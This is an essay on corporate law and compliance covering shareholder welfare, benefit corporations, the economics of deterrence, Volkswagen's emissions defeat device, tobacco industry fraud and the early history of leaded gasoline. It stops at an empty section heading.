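Einer Elhauge, in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005), gave a reason to want managers to give up some profit for the public good. Legal penalties never fit bad conduct perfectly, so every society also relies on guilt and disapproval. These affect the owner of a small polluting plant, who meets the local fishermen in town. They hardly affect the shareholders of a large company, who are scattered, anonymous and mostly unaware of what it does. If managers had to maximize those shareholders' returns, Elhauge argued, the corporate form would remove moral pressures that restrain ordinary business owners. The obvious risk is that managers may be generous with other people's money, or use the public interest as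 an excuse for laziness. He thought product markets, takeovers and shareholder votes kept that risk tolerable.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept Friedman's premise that managers work for shareholders but reject his conclusion. They argue that shareholders care about things besides money, and that a company can often prevent a harm more cheaply than its shareholders could undo it. Friedman's advice to pay out the profits and let people donate works well enough for charity, but it fails for the river plant, where the unregulated solvent adds just under 400 to profit and does 2,000 of damage. Shareholders who wanted to repair the river would have to spend about five times what they had gained. They would vote against using the solvent if they cared even a little over a fifth as much about losses downstream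 as about their own.

Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on such policies. A vote helps only if shareholders care and somebody tells them about the solvent, and the people downstream still have no vote. Texas has also made such votes harder to get. Since September 2025, listed companies with their main office in the state have been able to require anyone making a proposal to have held $1 million or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

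A benefit corporation names a public benefit in its charter. Under Delaware's 2013 law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. The best argument for the form is that it commits later managers as well as the founders, and protects them if they reject a high bid from a buyer who would abandon that benefit. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and courts give directors wide discretion in how they meet it.

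### Evidence from the Business Roundtable

Managers could also move away from shareholder primacy without a new legal form, and many said they would. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, had endorsed that principle since 1997. In August 2019 it issued a statement, signed by 181 chief executives, promising to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

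Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita tested whether the promise changed anything. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they asked the signers' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive had approved it without a board vote, which would be odd for a major change of purpose. For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), they read the governance documents of more than 130 public companies that had joined. Many had revised their governance guidelines by the end of 2020, but they generally added nothing that improved the position of groups other than shareholders, and most kept language favoring shareholders. When shareholders submitted proposals about implementing the statement, none of the companies accepted that the statement required any change. All of them kept paying directors in ways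 that tied their wealth closely to the share price.

This is good evidence that the signers didn't bind themselves to anything. It is weaker evidence about how they treated workers or the environment, which Bebchuk and Tallarita did not measure in these documents. Some companies said they had always looked after the other groups. The business judgment rule would have allowed this but not required it, and an executive whose wealth depends on the share price has a strong reason not to do it.

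## When fines deter firms and when they do not

Shareholder suits rarely enforce the duty to keep a company within the law, so most of the pressure to obey comes from government penalties. When those penalties are too weak, some firms break the law.

### Becker's model

Economists usually start from the model in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968). In this model, a person commits an offense if it offers more expected utility than any other use of the same time and money. Criminals can have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits.

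Let Y be the income from an offense, f the punishment expressed in money, and p the probability of conviction. The expected utility of the offense is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U measures how much the offender values each outcome. For a firm that cares only about average profit, this reduces to a simple rule: break the law if the gain exceeds p × f, the expected penalty.

Suppose a firm can gain $100 million by breaking a rule, keeps the gain even if it is caught, and has a 10% chance of being caught and punished. A $500 million penalty would cost the firm $50 million on average, which is only half of what it gains. Obeying the rule becomes more profitable only when the penalty exceeds $1 billion.

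In this calculation, a larger fine can make up for a lower chance of being caught. A 1% chance of a $10 billion fine has the same expected cost as a 10% chance of a $1 billion fine, but the government needs fewer inspectors to enforce it. Fines also cost society almost nothing because they only move money, while prisons are expensive. Becker concluded that if offenders were neutral about risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines.

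A firm can't pay a fine larger than its assets. If the firm in the example has $400 million in assets, including the gain, its expected loss is at most $40 million, so breaking the law is worth at least $60 million to it. Raising the fine above $400 million wouldn't change this. Only a higher chance of punishment, above 25%, could deter the firm.

### Why firms expect to pay less

A large company can further reduce its exposure by putting a risky plant into a subsidiary, because limited liability generally protects the parent's assets. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007) describes a study of about 2,000 chemical facilities in which subsidiaries released toxic chemicals at higher rates than other facilities. This fits the theory, but subsidiaries may differ from other plants in other ways, and many of the releases were probably legal.

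Legislatures sometimes cap fines. If the cap is $50 million, a firm that stands to gain $100 million from a violation comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught. Raising the cap can reduce violations. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, cite research by Stafford, who found that hazardous-waste violations fell after the maximum penalty rose.

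Delay reduces what a fine costs a firm. A firm that earns 8% a year on its money can cover a $1 billion fine due in ten years by setting aside about $463 million today. To deter the firm in the example, the fine would have to be nearly $2.2 billion.

Corporate fines also fall on the firm rather than on the managers who decide whether to break the law. A manager who collects a bonus for this year's profit may leave before the firm is fined. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, point out that managers who own little of a company's stock might break the law to enrich themselves even when this hurts the company. A larger fine does little to deter these managers, because shareholders bear most of it.

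Insurance also protects managers. Policies for directors and officers can pay to settle a lawsuit, but they do not cover executives convicted in court. Dyck and colleagues say this is why all the alleged frauds in their data ended in settlements. Settling lets executives keep their coverage, and no court decides whether they broke the law.

### Where fines work

Despite these problems, fines can strongly deter firms. Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. After a regulator fined a mill for water pollution, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds the following year, with other mills responding almost as strongly as the fined mill.

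The explanation fits Becker's model. Regulators punished few of the violations they knew about, so managers had to guess how likely a fine was, and they raised their estimate when a neighboring firm was fined. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

The mills were unusually easy to police. They reported their own discharges every month, and employees who falsified a report risked prison. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported different results when an inspector was present and found no significant difference. Violations were also uncommon to begin with, at a little over 2% of plants in an average month, so cutting them by two-thirds prevented only a small number.

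*The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed other research on pollution, most of it American, and reached a similar conclusion. The studies consistently found that inspections and penalties reduced later violations, both at the plants inspected or penalized and at others. Emissions fell too, so the improvement wasn't confined to paperwork.

Fraud is much harder to see than a discharge pipe. To estimate how much of it goes undetected, Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined these companies with unusual suspicion. Dyck and colleagues compared how often frauds that had begun before the collapse came to light at these companies and at companies with other auditors. If the two groups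 were equally dishonest, dividing the rate at the other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients shows what share of fraud comes to light in normal times.

The best estimate is that one-third of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This suggests that about 10% of large public American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The true detection rate could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients must have missed some frauds. It could be higher if those clients were more dishonest than other companies, though earlier studies had found no such difference. The cases ended in settlements, so these are alleged frauds.

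If one fraud in three is detected, the penalty must be more than three times the gain to deter a firm, even if every detected fraud leads to punishment. The evidence from the mills and the frauds suggests that fines work best where violations are easy to observe, but much of the harm that firms hide is hard to observe.

### When a fine becomes a price

A fine that is too small may increase the behavior it is meant to deter. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers, chosen at random, began fining parents 10 shekels (a little under $3) for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centers rose to almost twice their earlier rate and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. They did not change noticeably at the other four centers.

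Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine taught parents what would happen if they were late. Before it, a parent who was often late might have worried about some unknown consequence, such as losing the child's place. Afterward, the worst consequence seemed to be a 10-shekel charge. Another explanation is that the fine turned a duty to the teachers into a service parents could buy.

This is weak evidence about corporations. The offense was trivial, parents knew the center would notice, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a very large fine would have kept everyone punctual. The effect isn't universal even among parents. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin 2014) reports that late pickups in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month to 96 in the year after the town introduced a fine. That fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents'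 income, parents had helped design it, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. In a later survey that described a similar day-care situation, respondents also said that a fine would make them more punctual.

Firms do learn from fines, including those imposed on other firms. Paper mills learned to be careful when one of them was heavily fined, but a whole industry can also learn from a light fine that breaking a rule is cheap.

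### Volkswagen's defeat device

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Such software is a defeat device, which American law prohibits. Nearly 600,000 cars in the United States had it, and about 11 million worldwide.

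Volkswagen pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2017. It admitted that supervisors had realized they couldn't build a diesel engine that both met the new American emissions limits and attracted enough buyers. Cheating therefore gave the company access to the market. The risk of detection probably looked small, since regulators tested cars in laboratories by a published procedure.

The penalty was harder to predict. The law allowed up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars that regulators first identified. But in 2014 Hyundai and Kia had paid a civil penalty of $100 million, less than $100 per car, for overstating the fuel economy of more than a million cars. When investors sued Volkswagen for failing to warn them, the company cited that penalty as a reason it had expected a manageable fine. This was a defendant's argument about what managers expected once regulators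 were already asking questions, so it doesn't prove that anyone weighed the size and likelihood of a penalty when the engineers wrote the software.

If Volkswagen was betting that it would profit from cheating on emissions tests, it lost badly. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion, most of it for repairs, buybacks and settlements. The penalties were large enough to deter cheating, but they came too late. A firm can respond only to the penalty it expects, and earlier cases had given carmakers little reason to expect one this large.

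Volkswagen's managers paid much less than the company did. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within a week of the disclosure and denied wrongdoing. In 2021 he agreed to pay Volkswagen €11.2 million, and insurers paid about €270 million under the policy covering its executives. Two lower-ranking employees received prison sentences in the United States.

The American conduct is a case of unlawful harm that went undetected for years, and an agent that obeyed the law would not have written the software. The European case is less clear because the rules there also banned defeat devices but let carmakers reduce pollution controls when necessary to protect the engine. Several manufacturers relied on this exception to weaken the controls in cool weather, until the European Union's highest court read it narrowly in rulings from 2020 and 2022. A law-abiding agent with good lawyers might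 have done the same, but it is hard to think of a good-faith reading of the exception that covers software written to recognize a test.

### Three kinds of firm

Some firms obey when cheating would pay, and others break rules with nothing to gain. In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three kinds of firm, each with its own reason for breaking the law. Suppose the chemical plant on the river exceeds its solvent limit:

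- An amoral calculator exceeds it because the extra profit is larger than the expected penalty. The regulator should act like a police officer, with frequent inspections and heavy fines.
- A political citizen normally obeys, but thinks this limit is unreasonable, perhaps because the river has had no fish for decades. The regulator should explain the rule, and be willing to change it if the firm is right.
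- An incompetent organization exceeds it because the gauge is broken or nobody has read the permit. The regulator should act as a consultant and teach the staff what to do.

Shimshack's 2007 review summarizes research suggesting that all three exist. In a survey of Danish livestock farmers, those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28% higher than those who did not, which fits the idea that some violations come from ignorance. Among operators of 421 marinas and boatyards in the western United States, conservatives were more likely than others to worry about regulatory action, but less likely to feel a duty to comply.

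A regulator who assumes that every firm weighs fines against profits will waste fines on accidental violations, such as those caused by broken gauges, and antagonize managers who were willing to cooperate. But if the regulator assumes that every firm means well, the firms that do weigh fines against profits will break the law whenever it is profitable. An inspector on a first visit usually can't tell which kind of firm it is, and a firm that broke the law deliberately has every reason to pretend it was confused about the rules.

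### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite offer a way to regulate firms without knowing in advance which ones fines will deter. They observe that American business regulation is often ineffective even though it is more adversarial in tone than regulation elsewhere, and they propose combining persuasion with punishment. The regulator starts at the bottom of an "enforcement pyramid" by talking with the firm. If the firm doesn't improve, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, then criminal charges, and finally the loss of the firm's license.

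How a firm responds to the regulator helps show what kind of firm it is. An incompetent organization fixes the problem after the first visit, and a political citizen complies once it is persuaded, so only firms that keep resisting face severe penalties. According to John Braithwaite's website, firms are more likely to cooperate at the base of the enforcement pyramid when they can see that the regulator is able to escalate. On this view, the threat of losing a license works mostly by getting firms to comply before the regulator has to carry it out.

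A weakness of starting with warnings is that a firm that weighs penalties against profits can cheat until it is warned, then stop and keep the profit. Volkswagen kept cheating even after regulators questioned it. Researchers at West Virginia University reported in 2014 that its diesel cars had high emissions on the road, and regulators asked the company for an explanation. It blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, which gained it more than a year. The threat of losing sales led it to confess in September 2015, after regulators had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

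Statistical evidence modestly supports combining methods of deterrence. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 estimated effects from 58 studies of corporate crime. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect. Among single methods, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Studies of combined methods found a consistent deterrent effect on both companies and individuals.

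However, the underlying studies are poor. 3ie, an organization that appraises research reviews, rates its confidence in this review as "low". An earlier version, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), could calculate an average effect for only 19 of 40 categories. Most of those effects pointed toward deterrence but were not statistically significant, and a few pointed the other way. The weakest research designs tended to produce the most encouraging results.

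Fines worked at the paper mills, while softer measures had no detectable effect. The apparent conflict with the review comes from a difference in detection. Regulators already knew about nearly every violation at the mills from monthly reports, but the mills had lacked a reason to fear the consequences. In most corporate crime, the government first has to find the offense, and a fine by itself can't do that.

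### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

A government can change the expected penalty for a crime without changing the law. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials. The Justice Department resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines. In May it had also promised not to prosecute companies that reported their own crimes, cooperated fully and corrected the problem, provided there were no aggravating circumstances. The earlier policy had offered such companies only a presumption against prosecution. In November 2025 a judge granted the department's request to dismiss its criminal case against Boeing over the 737 MAX, after the company agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion.

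In Becker's terms, the pause on bribery cases lowered the probability of punishment. Leniency for firms that confess lowers the penalty but may raise the probability of punishment by exposing hidden crimes. If two-thirds of frauds normally stay hidden, the added detection could outweigh the smaller penalty. But a purely calculating firm confesses only when it expects to be caught anyway, so leniency depends on a credible threat of investigation.

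Granik (2026), in *The Search for Accountability in Corporate Criminal Law*, argues that companies remain hard to hold accountable because the United States has two distinct systems of criminal law, one for street crime and another for white-collar and corporate crime. In her account, this division is older than any one administration's policy.

The ban on foreign bribery remained law throughout the pause. An amoral calculator had more reason to pay bribes in the spring of 2025 than a year before, although a careful one would have remembered that prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case. An agent that obeys the law unconditionally had no more reason than before. Shimshack (2014), in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, calls environmental laws without monitoring and enforcement "largely nonbinding guidance". That warning is fair for firms that weigh penalties,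 but it would not apply to an agent that obeys unconditionally.

Becker's model allows for unconditional obedience. Besides the probability and severity of punishment, he included a term for everything else that affects the number of offenses, such as a person's willingness to break the law, and he suggested that education might reduce that willingness. If that willingness fell to zero, the odds of getting caught would no longer matter. Volkswagen's software and the hidden frauds are therefore evidence against relying on threats of punishment, but not against the case for unconditional obedience.

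## Tobacco and the line between lawful marketing and fraud

American cigarette companies deceived the public for decades, and a federal court eventually ruled that this was fraud. Selling cigarettes remained legal throughout. Only the harm done by the legal part of the business is direct evidence that an agent can obey the law and still cause harm.

WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) attributes more than 7 million deaths a year to tobacco, including over 1.6 million among non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke. The Surgeon General's 2024 report put the US toll at nearly half a million a year.

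### The plan of December 1953

On December 15, 1953, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, two studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer had made them fear for the industry's survival. They brought in the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

The tobacco companies also agreed not to compete on safety. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), an appeal ruling on the industry's fraud, quotes a planning memo from the firm on this agreement, which barred any company from claiming that a filter or a special tobacco made its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what". The agreement was meant to stop companies from advertising a safer product, as they normally would want to, because customers would learn from the advertisement that ordinary cigarettes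 were dangerous.

On January 4, 1954, the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at an estimated 43 million people. *TIRC Announced* reproduces the text. The companies said that experiments on mice were not regarded as conclusive and that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, adding, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They promised to put people's health above every other business consideration and to fund research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

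An honest executive could perhaps have signed this in 1954, when the best studies of smokers were only a few years old. But the companies defended the same "open question" position for more than forty years, while their own research increasingly contradicted it. Reynolds called the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy" in a press release 28 years after its scientists had described the presence of cancer-causing compounds in cigarettes as well established.

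### Paying for doubt

The promised research body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below the firm's own offices in the Empire State Building, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. John Hill, the firm's head, had persuaded the executives that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes the strategy as amplifying scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease and creating controversy among researchers. The companies could then cite the controversy as a reason for more research. Makers of leaded gasoline spread similar doubt.

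Much of this was legal. A company may fund research and choose which questions to pay for. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that makers of consumer products often support favorable research secretly without intending fraud. The tobacco companies committed fraud when they backed statements they knew to be false. After a 1981 study linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer, their trade association, the Tobacco Institute, ran advertisements claiming the study contained a statistical error. The trial court found that the institute knew there was no such error.

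### "Light" cigarettes and young smokers

Laboratories measured tar and nicotine with a machine that smoked every cigarette the same way, but people addicted to nicotine adjust how they smoke. When they switch to a weaker cigarette, they take more puffs, inhale more deeply or cover the ventilation holes with their fingers, mostly without noticing, and so take in as much tar as before. A 1978 memo at British American Tobacco acknowledged that most habitual smokers compensate this way. The companies still promoted low-tar brands to people who were worried about their health or thinking of quitting.

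In court, the companies argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, had approved the labels. In 1966 the FTC had permitted factual statements of the machine's readings, but not claims that a lower reading meant less danger. It then failed to act against the word "light" for decades, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that this inaction was not approval. Some "light" cigarettes had more tar than regular ones from the same company, so the label didn't even reliably reflect the readings.

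The trial court also found that the companies marketed to people under 21 and committed fraud by falsely denying it. Advertising that appealed to teenagers was not itself fraud, and Reynolds used the cartoon character Joe Camel from 1988 to 1997 without any court banning the character.

Voluntary restraint did little to fill this gap. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document written for a large British-based tobacco company. The document showed that companies knew voluntary marketing codes were ineffective and promoted them to prevent binding rules. *Harmful Marketing* describes an industry campaign that supposedly helped parents keep their children from smoking. The industry ran it in states considering marketing restrictions, and its real audience was politicians.

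### How warning labels protected the companies

In 1965 Congress required a health warning on every cigarette pack. The same law barred anyone from requiring other statements about smoking and health on the pack. A 1969 amendment also barred states from imposing requirements on cigarette advertising for health reasons, as long as the packs carried the federal warning.

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. The lawsuit she had started reached the Supreme Court, which held in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) that the 1965 federal cigarette labeling law did not block claims for damages but its 1969 amendment blocked some of them. Smokers could no longer argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but they could still sue over deliberate fraud. A company was therefore well protected if it printed the official warning and volunteered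 nothing more, but it could be held liable if someone proved it had lied.

In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court used the First Amendment to strike down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds.

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared nicotine a drug and issued rules to keep cigarettes away from minors. The Supreme Court struck down the rules by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The majority reasoned that drug law would require the FDA to ban a product as dangerous as cigarettes, but Congress clearly did not want a ban, since it had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority therefore concluded that the FDA could not regulate cigarettes at all. Congress did not give the agency authority over tobacco until 2009.

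### The racketeering case

The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law aimed mainly at organized crime. The government had to prove that the companies ran a joint enterprise through a pattern of crimes, in this case mail and wire fraud. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government.

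She found that the companies had lied about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine levels, "light" cigarettes, secondhand smoke and marketing to the young, and had suppressed documents and research to hide the truth. The government failed to prove one claim, that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

The strongest evidence came from the companies' own files. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was in the business of selling "nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1977 a Philip Morris lawyer warned the company's president that industry-sponsored research had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. A vice president of the Tobacco Institute admitted in writing that the institute's basic position might be found false or misleading. As late as 1997, the chief executive of Philip Morris testified that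 cigarettes were no more addictive than Gummi Bears.

The companies objected that the judge had combined what many employees knew without showing that any one person meant to deceive. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her ruling in 2009. It doubted that a company's intent could be established this way, but it didn't need to decide, because the evidence supported the conclusion that senior executives knew the truth. If the knowledge had been spread among many employees, the same false statements would have been much harder to call fraud.

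The remedies were weak for a fraud of this size. The part of RICO that the government used lets judges prevent future violations but not punish past ones, so an appeals court had already ruled out the government's demand for $280 billion in past profits. Judge Kessler refused to order a national program to help smokers quit. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to stop making deceptive statements and to publish corrections.

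The companies fought over the wording of the corrections for years. The appeals court held that they could not be made to announce that they had deliberately deceived the public (Justia, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, 2015). In 2017 it accepted a milder preamble (Justia, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, 2017). The corrections began running that November, nearly 64 years after the Frank Statement.

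### The 1998 settlement

The companies paid far more to the states. In the mid-1990s, state governments sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the largest manufacturers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to continue paying after that. They also agreed to:

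- stop targeting young people, and stop using cartoons and billboards;
- stop misrepresenting the health effects of smoking;
- make no more agreements to limit competition or information about health;
- dissolve the Tobacco Institute and the industry's research bodies.

The states dropped their suits in return, so no court ruled on their claims. Kessler later found that the companies had not fully complied with the agreement.

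Young people stopped seeing cigarette billboards, but the early evidence on magazines was discouraging. Charles King and Michael Siegel reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2001 that cigarette companies spent $58.5 million in 1998 and $59.6 million in 2000 to advertise brands popular with young people in magazines also popular with them. Those brands' magazine advertisements still reached more than 80% of young Americans in 2000, an average of 17 times each. Magazine spending fell in the next few years, but the industry's total marketing budget more than doubled between 1998 and 2003, according to the FTC, with most of the money going to price discounts.

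Youth smoking fell from 36% in 1997 to 1.4% in 2025, according to Goodlede's *U.S. youth smoking hits historic low of 1.4%*. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the federal survey behind the recent one began only in 1999 and includes younger children. The advertising limits also can't explain the whole decline, because the companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they had signed the agreement, taxes rose, and many places banned smoking indoors.

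### Whether smokers knew the risks

The industry's main defence was that everyone already knew smoking was dangerous, so nobody could have been fooled. Juries often agreed. The jury in Cipollone's case held her 80% responsible for her own illness.

This argument has some merit. Every cigarette pack has carried a warning since 1966. The economist W. Kip Viscusi analyzed a 1985 survey and found that people on average expected 43 of every 100 smokers to get lung cancer, several times the true rate.

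But a smoker can know that cigarettes cause cancer and still not know how hard it will be to stop. Philip Morris's top managers learned in 1985 that most smokers wished they didn't smoke. Compensation was even harder for smokers to know about, because they do it unconsciously and the companies understood it before government scientists did. The defence also doesn't cover deaths from secondhand smoke, because the people who died did not choose the risk.

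The defence also failed in law. The D.C. Circuit explained that a false statement can be fraud if its subject would matter to a reasonable buyer, even if many buyers don't believe it. The companies had also spent heavily for forty years telling people that the question was open, which suggests they expected some people to believe them. The defence is strongest when the buyer was an adult who took up full-strength cigarettes after about 1970, and weak when the buyer was a teenager or had switched to a "light" brand instead of quitting.

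### Regulation in late 2026

The 2009 law gave the FDA authority to regulate tobacco but barred it from banning cigarettes or requiring that their nicotine be reduced to zero. The agency must refuse to authorize a new product unless the applicant shows that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Cigarettes that were on the market in early 2007 are exempt from this test, and it's hard to imagine how they could pass it.

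The law also required color pictures of smoking's effects on every pack, but none has appeared. A court threw out the first set in 2012. On August 18, 2026, *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (Willett, 2026) kept the second set on hold because the FDA had required eleven warnings rather than the nine Congress had listed. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Califf (2026), a former head of the FDA, calls the difference trivial next to the lives at stake and notes that 140 countries already require such pictures.

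A proposed ban on menthol cigarettes has stalled too. The Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Menthol Cigarette Ban Proposal Nixed by Trump Administration* (2025).

The FDA's official policy is now not to act against certain unauthorized products, including vapes, while their applications are pending, once they pass an initial check that involves no scientific review. The agency will also publish a list of these products. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) challenged the guidance in court in July. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reports that officials expect the looser approach to bring potentially hundreds more vapes and nicotine pouches to market. The statute still requires authorization, so an agent that obeyed it literally would refuse to sell products that a shopkeeper relying on the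 list would sell.

### How much of the harm was lawful

Sorted by legal status, the main kinds of conduct look like this:

| Conduct | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Selling cigarettes to adults | Lawful then and now |
| Advertising them without health claims | Mostly lawful then and now |
| Advertising them on television and radio | Lawful until a federal ban took effect in 1971 |
| Using cartoons and billboards | Mostly lawful until the companies gave them up in 1998 |
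| Funding research likely to help the industry | Lawful then and now |
| Selling cigarettes as "light" | Disputed, later held unlawful |
| Denying disease and addiction while knowing better | Unlawful, and unpunished for decades |

The denials belong in the last row because they were safe only while the documents stayed hidden. A court that had seen the 1963 memo when it was written could easily have found later statements that nicotine was not addictive to be fraudulent. "Light" cigarettes are harder to classify. The companies' lawyers could have pointed to the FTC's long silence, but the internal research on how smokers compensated for lower nicotine would have badly weakened their defense.

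Nobody seems to have measured how many deaths fraud caused and how many lawful sales and advertising caused, but rough limits are possible. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012. Colditz (2026) reports in *The large and growing benefits of being smoke-free* that falling smoking rates have prevented more than 8 million deaths over six decades. If honesty from the companies would have prevented just a tenth more, the fraud caused about 800,000 deaths. If fraud instead caused nine-tenths of the 17.7 million deaths, lawful sales and advertising would still have caused almost 1.8 million.

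The lawful marketing and the fraud can't be fully separated. Doubt about the science probably delayed stricter laws, so some sales were lawful only because the fraud had worked. But Congress knew all the important facts by 2009, after Kessler's ruling, and it still chose to keep cigarettes legal. Almost 30 million people in the United States use combustible tobacco today, by Califf's count.

Liggett, a smaller manufacturer, shows roughly what obeying the law would have looked like. In the 1990s it broke with the other companies, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, put disclosures on its packs and helped the government's lawyers. Judge Kessler found it unlikely to commit fraud again and imposed no order on it, and it went on selling discount cigarettes.

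## Leaded gasoline, PFAS and harm from substances not yet restricted

Unlike cigarettes, which mostly harm the people who buy them, leaded gasoline and PFAS also harmed people who had never bought the product and usually didn't know they were exposed. For most of the twentieth century, American law let companies sell an industrial chemical until someone showed that it was dangerous. The manufacturer usually held most of the evidence, so people trying to prove harm depended on the company they suspected. The damage also took years to appear and often looked like ordinary illness.

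This arrangement gives companies a reason not to study whether their substances cause harm. A company may have to hand over a damaging study, but if no law requires the study, it can lawfully choose not to do it.

### The Kehoe rule

In 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stops an engine from knocking and lets it run more efficiently. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923. Workers who made the concentrated additive soon began to die, including five men at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, in October 1924. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead* describes front-page stories of workers driven to madness.

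The makers of tetraethyl lead suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference. He opened it by explaining that no federal law let his agency control interstate shipments of the substance, even if it turned out to injure public health (proceedings quoted in Nriagu, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*).

Everyone agreed that the deaths in the plants had to stop, and Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents, promised to stop them. How the exhaust would affect everyone else was a harder question. Several public health experts wanted restrictions, but they had little data, and most of the evidence came from the industry or studies it had sponsored.

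Robert Kehoe, a young physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, said the company would stop distributing leaded gasoline at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. But he argued that nobody should discard such a valuable product because of opinions. Historians call this the Kehoe rule. A New York doctor at the conference proposed the opposite rule, that leaded gasoline should stay off the market because it was under suspicion, until someone conclusively showed that it was not poisonous.

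A strict version of the doctor's rule would have kept many harmless products off the market because, as an industry writer pointed out in 1975, nobody can prove that a substance is absolutely safe. But under Kehoe's rule, the public would bear all the harm from a mistake. Even if lead was harmful, Ethyl would profit from it until the harm was proved, and Kehoe's promise to withdraw the product then had no legal force. The European Environment Agency reports that an alcohol additive was available that worked as well as lead and that experts considered cleaner.

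A committee of seven experts reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. It also warned that the slight build-up of lead it had observed might cause chronic disease after longer use, and asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service declined to fund the research and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry, which resumed sales that June.

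Kehoe later directed a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that the lead industry built for him. He was also Ethyl's medical director, and the industry paid his salary except for one dollar a year from the university. He described the laboratory as the only source of new information on safety standards for lead. He may have believed every result it published, but almost nobody independent was checking them.

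### How the rule fell

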